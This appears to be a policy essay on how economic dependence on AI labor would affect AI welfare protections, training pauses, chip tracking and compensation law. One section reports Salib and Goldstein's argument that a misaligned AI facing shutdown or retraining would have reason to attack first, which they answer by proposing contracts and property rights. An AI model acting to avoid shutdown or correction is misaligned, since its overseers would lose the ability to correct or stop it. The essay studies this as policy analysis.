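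Letting AI systems earn wages and own property would mostly redistribute money. If a company had to pay its AI systems, they would still do the work, so output might hardly fall even if shareholders lost a lot. But the payments might be tiny. Developers can copy a system whenever wages rise above the price of the computing power it runs on, so competition could push wages down to about that level.

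### Which protections dependence would block

Farm animals are a useful comparison because societies have relied on them for far longer than on AI. In 1999 the European Union banned the barren cages in which most laying hens lived, and gave farmers until 2012 to replace them. In 2018 California voters approved minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves by about 63% to 37%. Neither law stopped people from buying eggs or pork. No country with a large meat industry has come close to banning meat or letting animals keep what they produce.

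Dependence on AI labor would probably have a similar effect. It would still be possible to adopt rules on how AI systems are treated, but very hard to stop using their labor.

| Protection | Known adopters | Main cost | Likely effect of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending abusive conversations | Anthropic | A few lost conversations | Almost none |
| Keeping weights, interviewing models | Anthropic | Storage and staff time | Almost none |
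| Welfare evaluations | Anthropic, for some models | Some delay | Weaker rules and longer deadlines |
| Licenses and taxes | None | Delay and higher prices | Lower rates and more exemptions |
| Right to refuse work | None for ordinary work | Lost labor if refusals are common | Blocks it for essential work |
| Property and wages | None | Shareholders' profits | Less important than owners' opposition |
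| Ban on creating such systems | None | Designs that companies have to give up | Small at first, nearly decisive later |

Timing matters most for the ban in the last row. If it passed before anyone had built a system that was likely to be a moral patient, it would take away no existing labor. If it passed later, it would either exempt existing systems, leaving the most widely used ones unprotected, or force companies to switch them off. And if officials found that a system the economy already relied on met the law's definition, they would have a strong reason to change that definition.

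Even cheap protections can fail if too few people care about them. Hen cages became a political issue because people could see pictures of them and imagine the birds' discomfort. Campaigners for AI welfare have much less to show the public, because AI systems run in data centers.

### Preventing such systems without a ban

Lucius Caviola, who studies how people think about AI minds, doubts that a coordinated ban on creating them is realistic, though he thinks it might be a good idea in principle. Companies and governments have enormous incentives to build advanced AI, and conscious systems might appear as a side effect of other work. Legislators would also have to decide what probability of consciousness should trigger the ban. Caviola thinks a moratorium might be more feasible if the first digital minds were simulations of human brains in the 2040s rather than products of ordinary machine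 learning in the next few years.

The philosopher Bradford Saad agrees that a universal ban is out of reach for now, but argues that prevention is worthwhile without one. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad compares prevention to vaccination, which is worth doing even if it only makes a disease rarer. Governments could tax systems according to their "moral patiency markers", features that some theories associate with consciousness or moral status. Examples include having a body, learning continually and representing one's own mental states. Governments could also make companies insure themselves against penalties for mistreating AI systems, or require a license for any system whose markers passed a threshold. Companies might then avoid the markers just to save time and money.

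Taxing the markers would do little economic harm only if companies could avoid them without making AI less useful. Saad compares this to a builder choosing between two kinds of cement. One sets faster, but the project would finish on the same date with either because city inspections hold it up. Similarly, a system that keeps notes in an external file might do the same job as one that continually learns. Nobody knows how many markers have substitutes that keep AI as useful. If the most capable systems need the markers, a tax on them becomes a tax on capability, and economic dependence would make it harder to impose, as it does with any other limit.

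Saad also notes that once an industry has organized itself around a design, switching to another can be prohibitively expensive. This kind of lock-in could arise well before the economy depended on AI labor, because chip makers and developers would have built their products around one architecture, even if customers did not care which one they used.

As far as Saad knows, AI companies spend nothing on finding ways to train models without these markers. He would be delighted if they committed 0.01% of their research budgets, or $1 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion. He concedes that the taxes and licenses are well outside current political debate, and that companies might learn to hide the markers instead of removing them. An inspector might then approve a system that still had what the rule was meant to prevent.

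### Contracts and property as a safety measure

Some legal scholars would give AI systems rights whether or not the systems can feel. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future systems that match human abilities and have goals their makers did not intend. Under present law, such a system would belong to a company, which would want to switch it off or retrain it. Knowing this, the system would have reason to attack first.

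Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Attacking then yields 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one.

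A right not to be switched off does not solve this. If the right moves one unit of payoff from people to the AI, peace is worth only 2 to people, which gives them more reason to attack. People also could not credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems became more powerful. But trade can make both sides richer. If contracts add 2 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 5 to each and a surprise attack still only 4. Each side then prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can.

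They argue that even people who care mainly about AI suffering should prefer this approach, because it does not require anyone to settle what consciousness is. But the approach protects only systems that can bargain, so a system that could suffer but had no plans of its own would get nothing from the right to sign a contract.

Dependence would have a mixed effect on this proposal. The more people gain from AI labor, the more they would lose in a conflict, which strengthens the case for peaceful trade. But the companies that own the systems would have strong reason to oppose the proposal, because they would lose their most valuable property. A system that controlled its own labor could also threaten to withhold it, and an economy that relied on that labor would be in a weak position to bargain.

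### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the natural environment. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, and Utah did in 2024. In 2025, Ohio legislators introduced a bill that would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient, although scientists have not established whether they are.

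Dependence cannot explain the Idaho law, which passed before ChatGPT was released. Conservative Christian groups have driven many of the recent bills, and some opponents of AI personhood object on principle. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. For example, a company whose AI caused an accident might say that the AI was responsible, even if the AI had no money to pay the victims.

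That is a serious objection to carelessly designed forms of personhood. Legislators could partly answer it by keeping the developer liable as well, or by requiring insurance, as they do for drivers. The objection is much weaker against cheaper protections that don't require personhood. Laws against cruelty protect dogs, even though dogs are their owners' property and cannot sue anyone. A state that denied AI systems personhood could still require companies to store the systems' weights or let the systems leave abusive conversations.

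### Systems built to want their work

Comparing AI labor with slavery has an obvious weakness. Enslaved people were human beings whose suffering and desire for freedom were evident to everyone around them, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI systems. Developers also influence what a system wants, so they might one day build conscious systems that like working for people. Most of the gain from emancipation came from ending the harm that slavery did to the enslaved, and a system that truly liked its work would not be suffering that harm.

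It would be hard to tell whether a system liked its work. Long points out that current language models' reports about themselves are unreliable, because the models learn from human writing and their makers have an incentive to influence what they report. Slaveholders falsely claimed that the people they enslaved were content, but enslaved people kept running away, which was evidence against the claim. The AI case is harder to check because a developer can train a system to report contentment.

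Selecting for productivity doesn't reliably produce contentment. Breeders spent decades selecting meat chickens for faster growth, and as an unintended result, many of the birds now have trouble walking. Competition among AI developers could similarly favor systems that finish more work, regardless of what it is like to be one of them.

Some philosophers think that making a willing servant would be wrong even if it were happy. In one of Douglas Adams's novels, a restaurant serves an animal that was bred to want to be eaten and recommends its own shoulder to the diners. Many readers find this worse than eating ordinary meat. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that people should not design AI systems with human-like minds to value themselves too little. But few people think that breeders wronged the border collie by giving it a love of herding. The collie's case seems easier partly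 because herding is good for the dog, and because nobody believes the dog could have had a person's ambitions.

Contented systems would also lack political influence of their own. In Brazil and Saint-Domingue, enslaved people helped end slavery by leaving the plantations or taking up arms. Systems with no wish to leave would not put this pressure on their owners, so any protection would depend on people who sympathized with them, as it does for farm animals. Systems that wanted to leave and were able to could exert such pressure, but they are also the kind that safety researchers fear most.

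Caviola tentatively favors starting with willing servants, to the extent that developers can create them, and leaving open the option of more independent systems later. This would suit an economy that depends on AI labor, because the systems would have little reason to refuse work. But it would also encourage developers to treat any sign of discontent as a defect and train it away. If they succeeded, outsiders could not easily tell whether the training had removed the distress or only stopped the systems from expressing it.

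## Ways to keep later restrictions affordable

A government that isn't ready to restrict AI can still make a later restriction cheaper. It can plan a narrower law, slow the growth of reliance on AI labor, or decide in advance who will bear the losses. Some of these measures cost very little now, but none addresses every reason for restricting AI.

### Stopping training while existing models run

The cheapest restriction is Barnett's limit on training, which lets people keep using existing models. Lawyers call an exemption for existing activity "grandfathering". The legal economist Shavell argues that lawmakers should sometimes grandfather existing activity, for example when refitting an old factory would cost far more than the extra safety is worth. A similar argument applies to AI, because firms have organized work around existing models, while nobody relies on models that haven't been trained.

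Preparing such a law costs little. Engineers have to develop equipment that can distinguish training from inference without revealing what customers are doing, and that even a hostile state can't fool. Barnett wants governments to fund this work now because it has to get beyond prototypes. The only direct evidence that users would barely notice a halt comes from short pauses, such as OpenAI's in 2026.

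A fixed limit also loses its effect over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years at the slowest rate, or about 28 in two years at the fastest. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, and Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would also need restrictions on research. Officials could interview the fairly few people able to advance the field, but that would achieve much less once AI systems do the research themselves.

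Exempting models already in use from new restrictions fails if those models are dangerous. If an exempt model could help people make biological weapons, for example, it would stay on sale. Officials would then have to watch for forbidden uses or check that chips ran only approved models.

The exemption also fails if existing models are moral patients, because it would protect the work that harms them. Britain's ban on the slave trade had a similar gap, since it freed nobody who was already enslaved. A training limit could leave a larger gap, because companies could keep making as many copies of the old models as they liked.

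### Tracking chips and capabilities

Barnett recommends several preparatory steps, beginning with a record of who holds large numbers of AI chips. New chips would need location reporting that owners could not switch off. Small buyers would rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips. Export controls on chip-making equipment would keep production in a few places. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, incidents and chip holdings, perhaps with inspectors on site, as at nuclear power plants.

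Barnett doesn't estimate how much this would cost now. Companies would face more paperwork, sell fewer chips, and give up some secrecy. Small buyers would also depend more on a few large suppliers.

Tracking chips looks feasible for now because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power is in relatively few data centers. Barnett also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But chips are far easier to hide than missile silos. Smuggled chips leave no records, and armed forces may refuse to let inspectors in. Chips already sold lack the location feature, though this matters less as they wear out.

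Capabilities are harder to track than chips, since tests often miss important abilities and nobody knows which score should trigger a restriction. Tracking also doesn't reduce reliance, so a government could know where every chip was and still be unable to switch them off because its economy depended on them.

### Slowing adoption while harms are uncertain

Governments could slow the spread of AI until they know more about its harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this choice. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

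A sector should wait as long as its expected loss from switching is larger than its gain. The expected loss each year is:

chance the technology is harmful × chance the harm appears that year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

In the paper's main example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%. If it is harmful, the harm has a 5% chance of appearing each year. Half the sectors that adopted the technology are stuck with it. People grow more confident with each year that no harm appears, and after 20 such years they put the chance that the technology is harmful at about 8.4%.

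Suppose the harm in a sector would be three times its output, and the new technology improves by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one. After 20 years the new technology is 13% better. But being stuck with it would be as bad as losing about 211 years of output, because in the model the harm never ends and grows as the technology improves. The expected loss is 8.4% × 5% × 50% × 211, or 44% of a year's output. That is more than the 13% gain, so the sector should wait. It should switch after about 35 years, when the gain and the expected loss are both around 23%.

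In this example, full adoption across the economy takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves 1.8 points a year faster than the old one. Faster progress delays adoption because a more capable technology also does more harm. If the harm would be smaller than a sector's output, faster progress speeds up adoption instead.

The sector that waits 35 years gives up gains worth about four years of its output. If AI also led to better medicine, some people would die during the wait who could have been saved. The losses would be far larger if AI raised growth to the 10–20% a year that Amodei has suggested. The model can't represent that case, because it assumes that the technology improves more slowly than the 4% a year at which people discount the future.

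The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore a poor guide to policy. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs behind them are. They also assume that people learn about the harm equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mostly from using it, adopting it slowly to learn about the harm first would delay that learning. A country that waited alone would also fall behind its rivals.

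The result more likely to hold up is that firms adopt AI too early when other people bear part of the harm. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If it knows too little to set those taxes, it could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks small. Under such a rule, an advertising agency could use AI freely while a power grid operator had to wait.

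### Keeping a way back

An economy that can still work without AI can adopt it sooner. In the same calculation, the example sector could switch after about 16 years instead of 35 if only a tenth of the sectors, rather than half, would be stuck.

A firm can keep a fallback by retaining some people who still do the work themselves. In the earlier example, a $50,000 AI system replaced a department that cost $1 million a year. If the firm kept a fifth of the staff, its yearly saving would fall from $950,000 to $750,000. Few firms will pay this unless they have to, especially since much of the benefit would go to a future government that wanted to restrict AI.

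Regulators already require some industries to prepare fallbacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to change provider, and from January 2027 it is due to stop providers from charging for the switch. In North America, reliability standards require electricity grid operators to show every year that they can run the grid on backup systems for at least two hours.

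Fallbacks of this kind have worked in emergencies. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities restored it within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the switches by hand. They could do this because the substations still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

Existing rules would help much less with a ban on AI. A bank's plan for leaving one AI supplier will usually rely on switching to another, and a two-hour drill is a poor test of a year without AI. Regulators would have to ask for plans that use no AI model and test them for days or weeks. Even then, retained staff could not do all the work AI had been doing, so it would help to decide beforehand which tasks must continue, such as card payments and ambulance dispatch.

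### Deciding in advance who bears the loss

People who invest in data centers will want to know whether the government would compensate them if it banned what they had built. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that investors should generally bear the risk of a new law, just as they bear the risk of a new competitor. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, used floods as an example. If the government pays for flooded buildings, people build too much on flood plains. Likewise, if it pays for banned products, companies invest too much in products that may prove harmful.

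Suppose a data center costs $100 million and would earn $120 million, but there is a 30% chance that a ban will make it worthless first. Its expected earnings are $84 million, so it isn't worth building. If the government promises to refund the cost after a ban, the expected return rises by $30 million to $114 million, and the investor builds it. Promised compensation therefore leads investors to build more of the assets that make a later ban expensive. Kaplow adds that interest groups lobby harder for favors if they expect to be compensated for losing them.

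The usual reply is that owners fight a reform harder if they won't be compensated. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, describe Saul Levmore's version of this argument, which is that a reform without compensation may be best in theory, but if the losers are strong enough to block it, the choice is between a reform with compensation and no reform. Parliament arguably faced that choice over slavery in 1833. Masur and Nash also note that Kaplow's case relies partly on private insurance, but nobody sells insurance against changes in the law, mainly because insurers don't know how to price it.

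Kaplow accepts that paying people who lose from a reform can weaken opposition to it. But politically influential losers may get paid whether the reform is good or bad, while other losers get nothing.

The two arguments mostly concern different investments. Kaplow's applies to data centers that haven't been built, while Levmore's applies to assets that owners already have and would defend. A legislature could rule out compensation for assets bought from now on and leave open whether it would compensate owners for older ones. Investors might not believe that it would refuse to pay, since a later government could give in to pressure. Masur and Nash suggest that the legislature decide whether to compensate owners at all and let an independent agency decide the form and division of the payments, which would give lobbyists less influence over them.

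### What American takings law might require

American legislators can't always refuse payment. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts have long applied it to seizures, and since 1922 also to regulations that go "too far".

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had bought two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a government must pay the owner when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless older principles of property law already prohibited that use. The Court gave other property less protection, saying that owners of goods should know a new rule might make them worthless. That would weaken a claim for compensation by a company whose chips lost their value under a new restriction.

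If a restriction leaves the property with some value, courts use the test from the 1978 *Penn Central* case. They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and how closely the government's action resembles a seizure (Musser 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*). AI executives have publicly asked for regulation, so they would find it hard to argue that they never expected any.

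Older cases also favor the government. *TakeTok*, a legal article on the attempt to ban TikTok, describes how Kansas banned brewing in the nineteenth century and owed a brewer nothing. In the Second World War the federal government closed gold mines to free up resources for copper, and the Supreme Court again found no taking. But when the government took possession of coal mines during the same war, it had to pay.

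Recent rulings on bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, show how unsettled the law on compensation is. The government ordered owners to destroy the devices or hand them in. The Federal Circuit's *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) rejected a claim for compensation because, as Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021) reports, federal machine-gun law had always limited the owners' rights. The Supreme Court later struck down the order. inversecondemnation's *CFC Govt Ordering Destruction of Bump Stocks Could Be a Physical Taking* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court of Federal Claims let a case over 85,000 bump stocks go ahead, along with a claim over the maker's patents.

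A company's most valuable property may be the weights of its models. Musser explains that copyright and patents protect weights poorly, so companies rely on trade secrecy, which protects them only until the secret is public. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. xAI is now challenging a California law on training data, arguing that forced disclosure is a taking. A court refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI has appealed. LawAI notes that the law covers models released before it passed, which could strengthen xAI's claim.

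The table gives a rough guess at how different measures would fare.

| Measure | Owners' claim to compensation |
|---|---|
| Pause on training | Weak, since existing models and chips keep much of their value |
| Ban on running models | Uncertain, since the loss is large but the purpose is safety |
| Order to destroy chips or weights | Stronger, unless a court accepts that there was an emergency |
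| Publishing a company's weights | Strong if the government had promised secrecy |
| Taking company shares | Strongest |

The last row now has a real example. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take stock in AI companies, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that this would violate the clause. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose taxes on use, which leave ownership unchanged.

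Congress could improve its position simply by stating now that it may later recall chips or models without payment. Buyers would then have less reason to expect compensation and, by Kaplow's reasoning, would invest more cautiously. Musser recommends that AI laws include a procedure for compensation claims, such as arbitration. Without one, a court that found that the government had taken property might strike down the whole law instead of ordering payment.

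### The price of a buyout

If a government chose to compensate companies, it could pay for their equipment instead of their expected profits. Suppose firms spent $50 billion on AI chips three years ago, $100 billion two years ago, $200 billion last year and $300 billion this year. These sums are invented, but they rise steeply, as real spending has. For each year's chips, the government would pay the purchase price multiplied by the share of their life that remains. If chips last five years and were bought, on average, in the middle of the year, this year's chips have 90% of their life left, last year's have 70%, those from two years ago have 50% and those from three years ago have 30%, so the government would pay $475 billion in total.

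The table shows how the bill changes with the life of the equipment and the length of notice before the ban, assuming firms stop buying equipment when the government announces it.

| Life of the equipment | Immediate ban | Two years' notice | Four years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $367 billion | $50 billion | $0 |
| 5 years | $475 billion | $220 billion | $30 billion |
| 15 years | $592 billion | $505 billion | $418 billion |

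With four years' notice of a ban, chips that last five years would cost the government almost nothing, but equipment that lasts 15 years would still cost it over $400 billion. A training pause would cost less than a ban because owners could still use the chips to run existing models.

Even the immediate bill of $475 billion is less than a third of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion market value. If the government compensated Anthropic's shareholders at the rate British slaveholders received, 44% of value, it would pay them $660 billion, more than the price of all the chips in the example.

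Paying for chips would therefore leave most of the investors' loss uncompensated. Much of the money would also go to cloud companies that own the hardware, so shareholders in AI developers would have as much reason to resist restrictions as before. The calculation leaves out buildings and power connections, though owners could use these for other purposes.

### Rushes before a deadline

Advance notice of a ban reduces compensation, but it also gives people time to do more of what will be banned. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. South Carolina had closed its trade but reopened it at the end of 1803. Traders brought in about 40,000 people over the next four years, with the largest number in 1807, the last legal year. The deadline explains only part of this increase, because cotton was booming and the Louisiana Purchase had opened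 new land to planters.

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn made a similar argument about fossil fuels in 2008 and called it the "green paradox". Suppose an oil company can make $40 on a barrel today or $80 in ten years. At a discount rate of 7%, the later profit is worth about $41 now, so the company waits. If it expects climate policy to halve the later profit, waiting is worth only about $20 now, so it pumps the oil today. A policy meant to reduce emissions could then raise them for a while.

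Tests of the green paradox have given mixed results. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) studied the years between the announcement and the start of American limits on sulfur pollution. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, but power plants did not burn more high-sulfur coal, partly because of other rules and market conditions. Lemoine (2017) estimated that the expectation that the Waxman–Markey climate bill would become law had raised emissions by about 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, or around 0.2% of a year's American total. Norman and Schlenker (2024) used oil prices to estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil use at the time by 2–4%. The effect seems real, but its size is very uncertain.

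Buyers have already rushed to order AI chips before new restrictions. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese technology companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export rules. About $4 billion of the order was due for delivery in 2024, but the rules arrived in October 2023 and covered those chips, so most of the order probably never reached the buyers. Barnett expects governments to stockpile chips before a worldwide limit, to keep some computing power unmonitored. Factories can produce only so many chips at short notice, which would limit the size of a stockpile, and the danger from it would fade over several years as the chips became outdated.

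A rush to train models would do more lasting damage. A lab with a year's warning could start its largest training run early and finish a dangerous model just before the deadline, and nobody could later prove that it had deleted every copy. Long notice is therefore much safer for a ban on using models than for a limit on training them. A law could give users several years to find alternatives but stop large training runs and chip sales on the day it took effect. Legislatures debate in public, so labs would still get some warning unless officials could first impose a temporary limit under existing powers.
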